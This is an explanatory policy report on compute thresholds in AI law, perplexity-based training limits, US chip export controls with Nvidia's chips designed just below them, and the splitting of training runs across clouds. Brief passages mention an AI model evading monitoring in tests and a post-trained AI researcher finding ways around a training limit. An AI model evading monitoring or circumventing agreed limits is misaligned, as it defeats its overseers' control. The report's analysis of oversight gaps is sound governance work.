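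Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature kept the 10^26 line and defined more fully what counts towards it: the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Any amount of fine-tuning therefore counts. The definition does not mention distillation, synthetic data or auxiliary models, so if a student model is trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs, only the student's own training compute appears to count.

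Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model above the threshold has to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. The transparency report is required only for models above the threshold, so a company with one such model does not have to publish reports for its models below it.

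According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition. They raised the revenue figure from $100 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Starting in 2027, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, which would need the legislature's approval. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

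New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely, so the distillation clause is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

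Under the New York clause, coverage depends only on which model the student was distilled from, so no one has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to assign to the student. But the teacher must itself be above 10^26 operations, so a student distilled from a model trained with 0.9×10^26 would be outside the clause however capable it was.

### Four ways to need less training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four techniques that can make a model more capable while keeping its counted compute low. Developers use all four for ordinary engineering reasons. Pistillo and Villalobos take their estimates from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes, and call for more precise estimates.

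The worry with fine-tuning is that a developer could improve a model just below the threshold instead of training a new one above it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. They therefore recommend counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. If a model trained with 0.95×10^26 operations were fine-tuned with another 14 per cent, the official count would stay at 0.95×10^26, although the real total would be 1.08×10^26. At 16 per cent the official count would jump to 1.10×10^26, a jump that does not occur under California's rule.

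The 15 per cent figure also looks too high for newer kinds of training. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems at length. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If so, a 15 per cent rule would have excluded it. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of training, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer, and Epoch AI is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

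Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute and raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. Under both the 15 per cent rule and California's rule, this run would have counted towards the model's total compute, but it would have raised that total by only 20 per cent.

The paper uses **model reuse** to mean several ways of training one model with the help of another, of which distillation is the best known. In kickstarting, a student learns by trial and error while also imitating a teacher. It imitates less as it improves, so it can end up better than the teacher. In reincarnation, a developer starts a new learner from the data or behaviour of an earlier one instead of from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and they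 want regulators to allow for this. A student trained with 1.2×10^25 operations would then count as having used up to 1.2×10^26.

This correction is hard to apply because it gives the saving only as "up to" a maximum. A regulator can't observe how much compute a particular student model saved, and applying the full factor every time would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations for every reused model. The saving can also exceed the stated maximum. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute, or about 33 times less, excluding the teacher's training.

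Developers can also expand a trained model by adding parameters, for instance by copying some of its layers, and then continue training it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, this saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. To correct for the saving, a regulator would divide the compute used by 0.8 if it was 20 per cent, or by 0.24 if it was 76 per cent. A model that took 0.5×10^26 operations, including those used to train its smaller predecessor, would then count as anywhere from 0.63×10^26 to 2.1×10^26. Because that range spans the 10^26 line, a regulator couldn't tell from it whether such a model should be covered.

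The fourth technique is to use more compute for inference, when the model answers prompts. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can make up for about a 100-fold reduction in training compute. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction.

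These ratios suggest that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26, but only by using 1,000 times as much compute per answer. A model with 100 billion parameters normally uses about 2×10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so an answer of that length would take about 2×10^17. The developer saves about 10^26 FLOP in training, and roughly 500 million such answers would use that up. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, but a company that wanted a few million very good answers, say for its own research, would use far less compute overall.

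Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for inference when calculating compute thresholds. This is harder than accounting for the other three techniques because training compute is fixed when training ends, whereas each user can choose how long a model works on a problem. A regulator would have to assume some inference budget, most naturally in a capability test that gives the model a large budget to see what it can do.

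### What the usual sum leaves out

Calculations under the Biden order and Epoch AI's estimates both add pre-training compute to post-training compute, which is the compute used to refine the model afterwards. When European legislators were drafting the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total, so it made little difference whether a rule counted anything else. Epoch AI argues that this is no longer the case, and that changing the threshold cannot fix the problem.

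The sum wrongly treats all training operations as equally useful. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long, because it would soon have taken up most of the compute that developers had. But even when a large share of the total goes to reinforcement learning, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability if one developer divided it better between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

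Some of the computation that goes into a model is also left out of the count. In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, most rules count only the student's training and omit the compute used to train and run the teacher. This affects leading developers as well as imitators, since Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation from a much larger one called Behemoth. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

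Synthetic data is also becoming harder to define. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The compute used to build such an environment helps to train the model, but it is unclear whether it counts as generating training data. Reward models raise a similar question. OpenAI researchers gave much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to models that check and score answers, and no compute threshold would have counted the compute used to train those models.

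Finally, the product built around a model can improve its performance without any more training compute. OpenAI's o3 does better on benchmarks when it has tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming. Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful for choosing which models to scrutinize, but wants regulators to combine them with tests, or to regulate companies and high-risk uses instead of single models.

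### Frontier Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest evidence so far that the US threshold can miss leading models. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that this total covers post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. The figure is therefore close to what California's law counts, whereas a total for pre-training alone would be no surprise. The clarification, as reported, does not extend to synthetic data, teacher models or experiments, which could add a great deal of compute.

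Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that because of the word "most" in the statement, Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. If they were, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law and has to follow the rules that apply to the company, but it would not owe transparency reports for its smaller models.

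The disclosure shows two separate problems with compute thresholds. The first is that outsiders estimate training compute poorly. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 3.0×10^26 FLOP by the short formula. After the disclosure he revised this to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 0.73×10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of his first estimate and below the threshold. Both estimates are meant to fit the same public evidence on prices, and he reconciled them by changing his assumptions about the number format and how fully the chips are used.

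That error is much larger than the factor of two between careful estimates made with the developer's data. Our World in Data, a research publication, reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and that many of these are the newest leading models. A regulator who used public estimates to look for undeclared models would have wrongly suspected Anthropic and had no figures for many other models. The remedy is simple in principle, since Anthropic knows its own figures and a law can require it to file them.

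More accurate compute figures would not solve the second problem, which is that capable models now fall below the threshold without any attempt at evasion. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic held its compute down to avoid regulation. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that the methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient. If so, Fable 5 was well above the threshold, but a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, which is right at the threshold.

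Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Both can be true if most of the compute goes into working out how to train a model and only a modest part into the final run. A rule that measures one run at a time would then cover only the smaller part, which is one reason for the proposals to limit a company's research compute.

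It is unclear how far other companies resemble Anthropic. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's highest estimate is 9.4×10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that the seven highest are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Even if the Astra estimate were four times too high, as Nesov's estimate for Opus seems to have been, Astra would still be well above the US threshold. The threshold therefore still covers some frontier models, but a developer's absence from the list is weak evidence about its models.

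The implications are worse for international agreements. backslashN argues that many of these agreements rely on the idea that dangerous training needs clusters too large to hide, and another commenter adds that secret projects now look easier than planners assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. By his estimates, matching the strongest current Claude models would still take more than 10^26 operations.

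### Lower the threshold, raise it or give it up

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had argued against fixed thresholds in 2024, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion and was released about seven months earlier. By the short formula, Llama took about 7×10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4×10^24. This roughly fivefold gap in compute is much smaller than the gap in size, but it is still a large shift for seven months. Hooker also stressed that many ways of improving a model add nothing to its training compute. She would prefer thresholds that are updated as the field changes and an index that combines compute with other signs of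 risk.

Heim and Koessler, who want compute used only as a first filter before tests, accept much of this and also want regulators to update thresholds and add other metrics. They and Hooker differ mainly over whether a crude filter is better than none. The serious error for such a filter is missing dangerous models, because nobody will test them, whereas the tests will clear any harmless models it catches. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of such misses, so it weakens the case for setting the filter at 10^26 more than the case for filtering by compute at all.

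According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. This would match the EU's threshold and cover many of Anthropic's own models. In 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that harm start-ups, and a lower threshold is open to the same objection.

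The concern about smaller developers is reasonable. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, which cost $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, but few can raise the $140 million needed for 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, less than half as many as above 10^25. But the concern is much weaker if the lower line applies only to developers with large revenues, as Anthropic's proposal seems to intend and as California already does for its heavier duties. A revenue test would, however, exempt a company with billions from investors and no customers yet.

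A lower number would also go out of date. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, an illustrative rate, a tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress. Epoch AI warns of the opposite problem: developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold will catch more and more models, and regulators will have to raise it or handle the larger number of models. No single number can correct for both problems, because growing compute budgets push ordinary models over the line while better methods let dangerous ones stay under it.

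Kumar and Manning consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. They forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number of covered models stable, but it would not solve the problem Anthropic raised. With GPT-6 Astra at 9.4×10^26 operations, the threshold would be 0.94×10^26, almost the same as the current US threshold, and most of the 2026 Claude models could still fall below it.

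The choice will matter more if the duties grow. In November 2026 California's government recommended mandatory standards for AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to a press release from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also wants the power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. A model missed by the threshold avoids some paperwork under today's law, but under rules like these it could go without the only outside testing it would get.

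### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on loss, a measure that better methods do not weaken in the same way. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's abilities come mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well it does this, and lower is better. At each step in a test text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity, which is the same thing as the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

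A developer that finds a more efficient method gets a lower perplexity from the same compute, so perplexity reflects progress that a compute threshold misses. It also gives a warning before reinforcement learning starts, and unlike most benchmarks, it does not run out of hard questions. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's own test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

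OpenAI could reach that range soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 scored 0.732. If the faster rate holds, a further drop of 0.032, to 0.700, will take about two and a half months. At that rate, a limit that took a year to negotiate would come too late, but the trend is fitted to less than a year of models and may not last.

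The measure is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln *p* totalling 70 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.70 and 0.56 per token, and only the first appears to respect a minimum of 0.69. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this. OpenAI also measures perplexity on its own private code, but Larsen and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily build a test set for everyone.

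A more serious weakness is that perplexity ignores everything that happens after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. California's compute count is the better measure in this respect because it includes reinforcement learning, though it counts those operations the same as any others.

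Larsen and colleagues doubt that a limit on perplexity would hold for long on its own. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. They also expect companies to game the measure, since a model can be made worse at predicting text without becoming less useful. To catch this, somebody would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether it has hidden abilities.

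They also see a risk in what they call overhang. While the limit is in force, researchers keep discovering better methods that nobody may use in a full training run. If a company then breaks the agreement, or a thief takes the methods, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. They note that almost every way of slowing AI down has some version of this problem, and they would prefer to limit research on pre-training methods as well.

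Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming, and the companies could then tighten the standard. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but would not base a limit on it alone. He would also track capability after training, whether a model can evade monitoring in tests, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index is harder to game than loss because a developer that wants to look weak on it has to ship a worse product or lie, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

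## US chip export limits and the chips designed to fall just below them

The US limits sales of AI chips to China according to each chip's speed. Estimates of a training run's compute can be wrong by 30 per cent or more, but a chip's theoretical peak speed is fixed by its design, and the manufacturer publishes it. A designer can therefore aim for a speed only a per cent or two below a limit. Nvidia has done this several times since 2022, so the export rules are an unusually well documented case of a company designing products around a compute-related limit.

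### Arithmetic and link speed in the 2022 test

The first limits came in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. A chip needed a licence for China, which the bureau would normally refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more.
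- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic to its working memory.

Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits puts different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The EU's training threshold counts every operation equally, regardless of precision.

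These limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (a score of 4,992) and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded both limits. Testing link speed made sense because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results.

A chip that met only one of the conditions was exempt, so Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed and slowed the links between them. The A800 was an A100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with links slowed from 900 to 400. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the chips in each pair as nearly identical. The reduction had to be permanent because the rule also covered any chip that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

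An H800 takes 2.25 times as long as an H100 to move the same data over the links between chips. If a cluster of H100s spent a tenth of its time waiting for data to cross these links, the same job on H800s would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125 times as long, or 12.5 per cent longer. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by sending data while the chips are calculating.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. According to its technical report, pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the short formula. That is 35 per cent of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak, an ordinary level of utilisation. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the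 peak is twice as high.

The slow links hampered DeepSeek. Its engineers avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model between chips, because it depends on fast links, and they set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to handle communication. DeepSeek still trained a model that competed with the best American ones of the time.

### Total processing performance and performance density

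A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips below its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test with one that no longer included link speed, according to a law-firm summary in the National Law Review (2023). The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the link-speed test, but the new text for these chips contains none. The A800 and H800 therefore needed a licence based on their arithmetic performance alone.

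The new test uses two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest resulting TPP counts. The die area used to calculate performance density includes only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors.

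The bureau added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 6.04. The table shows the limits for data-centre chips sold to China.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
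|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to the bureau |

For chips in the last two rows, the seller notified the bureau, which had 25 days to object. In the terms used earlier, the bureau set a trigger below something close to a cap. This design is sound where companies are likely to make products that fall just below a limit, because the regulator learns about those products before they ship.

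Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, exceeded that limit, as *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of the controls, points out. Nvidia then released the 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### How close the H20 came

Nvidia's main data-centre chip for China under the new test was the H20, launched in 2024. Nvidia's specifications give it 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion 8-bit ones. Either way, its TPP is 2,368:

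148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Nvidia's H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, so its performance density, which is TPP divided by area in square millimetres, is 2.91. With a density between 1.6 and 5.92, the chip would have required notice if its TPP had been 2,400, which corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H20 performs 148 trillion. At its actual TPP, notice would have been required only from a density of 3.2, and the H20 was 9 per cent below that. Nvidia could therefore sell it without even notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security.

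Del Sozzo and colleagues name the H20, L20 and L2 as the best chips that Nvidia could export. Each is just below a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 2% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.24 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

This pattern would be hard to explain by chance. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) states that Nvidia designed the H20 line to comply with the earlier limits.

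The density limit made compliance expensive. If Nvidia had put the H20's arithmetic performance on a chip half the size, the density would have been 5.8 and the sale would have required notice. To stay exempt, Nvidia had to use a full-size chip with only about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic performance.

### Strong where nobody was measuring

The 2023 test did not cover link speed or memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its working memory. The H20 equals or beats the H100 on both.

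| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Links (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion active parameters stored in 8 bits each, they take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, so the H20 can generate tokens roughly 19 per cent faster for a single user, even though its arithmetic is far slower.

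The H20's advantage disappears when the chip serves many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every user and arithmetic speed limits output. At two operations per parameter, the H20's 8-bit arithmetic allows at most about 2,100 tokens a second across all users, and the H100's about 14,100. In this simple model, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. Real services also read each user's earlier text from memory, which favors the H20 further when conversations are long.

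The H20 is much weaker than the H800 in ordinary pre-training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Matching DeepSeek's 54-day pre-training run at the same utilisation would take about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. But reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since 2023, and the H20 is comparatively good at generating the attempts that a model learns from. This shift made the 2023 test a poorer guide to a chip's usefulness, although neither the chip nor the rule had changed.

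Longer-term hardware trends point in the same direction. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and bandwidth about eightfold. As arithmetic speed outgrows memory bandwidth, a limit based on arithmetic speed alone tracks a chip's capability less closely.

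### The regulators' replies

The most obvious response is to measure more quantities, and the bureau has done so several times. It added performance density in 2023 and a limit on high-bandwidth memory, based on bandwidth per square millimetre, in December 2024. The memory limit applied only to memory sold as a separate part, so it did not cover the H20, whose memory was already built in.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to the company's securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025). The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also applied to AMD's MI308, a rival chip (Fortune, 2025).

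A requirement of this kind is hard to design around. Nvidia's filing gives no formula for how much memory bandwidth makes up for slower links, so engineers have no exact number to aim for. But a company may also not find out where the limit is until it has built the product. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). If every successful design risks this treatment, companies will either stay well below the published limits, which would suit the regulator, or lobby harder.

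The 2023 revision and the H20 licence requirement both came after the chips they restricted had gone on sale, and neither affected chips already delivered. The A800 had been on the market for about a year, and Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter in which the licence requirement was introduced. *Whack-a-Chip* adds that Chinese buyers stockpile in anticipation of the next restriction. In 2023 the bureau rejected long delays before its rules took effect because they would give buyers in China time to stockpile.

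### Whether a compliant chip is a failure

Nvidia broke no rule by selling the A800, H800 or H20 while they were below the limits. A company that reduces a product's performance until it qualifies has complied with the law, unlike a smuggler. The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have taken a similar view in 2023. When a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". The regulator is responsible for correcting a threshold that is set in the wrong place.

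The sale of chips designed to fall just below a threshold can be evidence that the threshold works. Without the rules, Nvidia would presumably have sold China the H100. The rules' success depends on how much worse the substitute was at the work the government wanted to hinder. The H800 kept all of the H100's AI arithmetic performance, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on a modest cluster of them, so the 2022 test did little to hinder training. The H20 had 85 per cent less arithmetic performance than the H100, so the 2023 test made large training runs much more expensive, though it did much less to hinder the use of finished models.

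*Whack-a-Chip* is more critical of the controls, calling them "leaky proxies". It argues that machine-learning advances have eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect, so further limits on high-end chips will not be enough to hold back Chinese AI. It also predicts that Chinese companies will keep using whatever chips fall below the next threshold. The evidence on the H800 supports this. But the argument shows only that chip limits are insufficient on their own, not that they have no effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that, before the policy changed again, the best controlled chip had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best uncontrolled one. A fixed chip limit also becomes more restrictive as the leading chips improve, unlike a fixed limit on training compute, which weakens as training methods improve. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, however, as Nvidia's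 best chip of 2025, the B300, had only twice the bandwidth of the H20.

### The rules in late 2026

The ban on the H20 did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might allow sales again as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026 the bureau went further and began to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. These limits cover Nvidia's H200, which has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. They also just cover AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set the limits to fit existing chips.

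The published test now includes memory bandwidth, but its limit is high enough to let through chips far stronger than the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The chips still need licences, so how many China receives depends on the officials who grant them. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

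The government has tightened access to chips outside China. A Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). After the first rule in 2022, a commenter warned the bureau about rented computing. The bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

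## Splitting a training run among cloud accounts or small clusters

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 count the operations that go into one model, wherever the chips are. Splitting a run among five data centres therefore doesn't change its total. Outsiders who might check the total see only part of it, since a cloud company sees its own customers and an inspector sees one site. If each has to act only when its own part is large, nobody will notice a large run split into small parts unless somebody adds them together.

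In banking, "structuring" means breaking a large payment into smaller ones that the bank doesn't have to report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the term to developers who divide or disguise computation to avoid regulation. But a regulator can't treat a divided run as evidence of bad faith, because developers also have ordinary reasons to train in several places. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay from Hyperdimensional, mentions the shortage of electricity at any one site and the chance to pool spare chips.

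### Identifying who rents the chips

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that these companies could help regulators by protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers report and cutting off those who break the rules. Most of this requires knowing who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require bank-style identity checks for customers who rent AI compute.

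Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the idea. It told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in January 2024. Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* traces the proposal to that order and a 2021 order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. Hyperdimensional objected that the proposal covered models with "potential capabilities" for cyberattack, which a cloud company could hardly know before training.

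The bureau appears never to have finalised the rule, and the 2023 order behind it is no longer in force. In May 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel. Chinese companies could then legally rent restricted chips, even in data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote use of a chip as an export, giving the bureau power to regulate it. A first version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and a revised version had passed the House by May 2026.

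A single rental contract can already be large. Tan reports that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Each chip performs about 2.25×10^15 16-bit operations per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation 2,300 of them perform about 6.5×10^25 a year. They would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in eight weeks and reach 10^26 in about 18 months. Tan's view that this is enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too little to train new ones therefore seems too reassuring. Two contracts of that size with different providers would together reach 10^26 in nine months.

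### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a cloud company can calculate an upper limit on each customer's compute from the chip-hours it bills. A bill for 50 million H100-hours, for example, means at most 1.8×10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation the figure is 0.72×10^26, so the bill alone doesn't show whether the customer passed 10^26. The customer may also have spent many of those hours serving a finished model.

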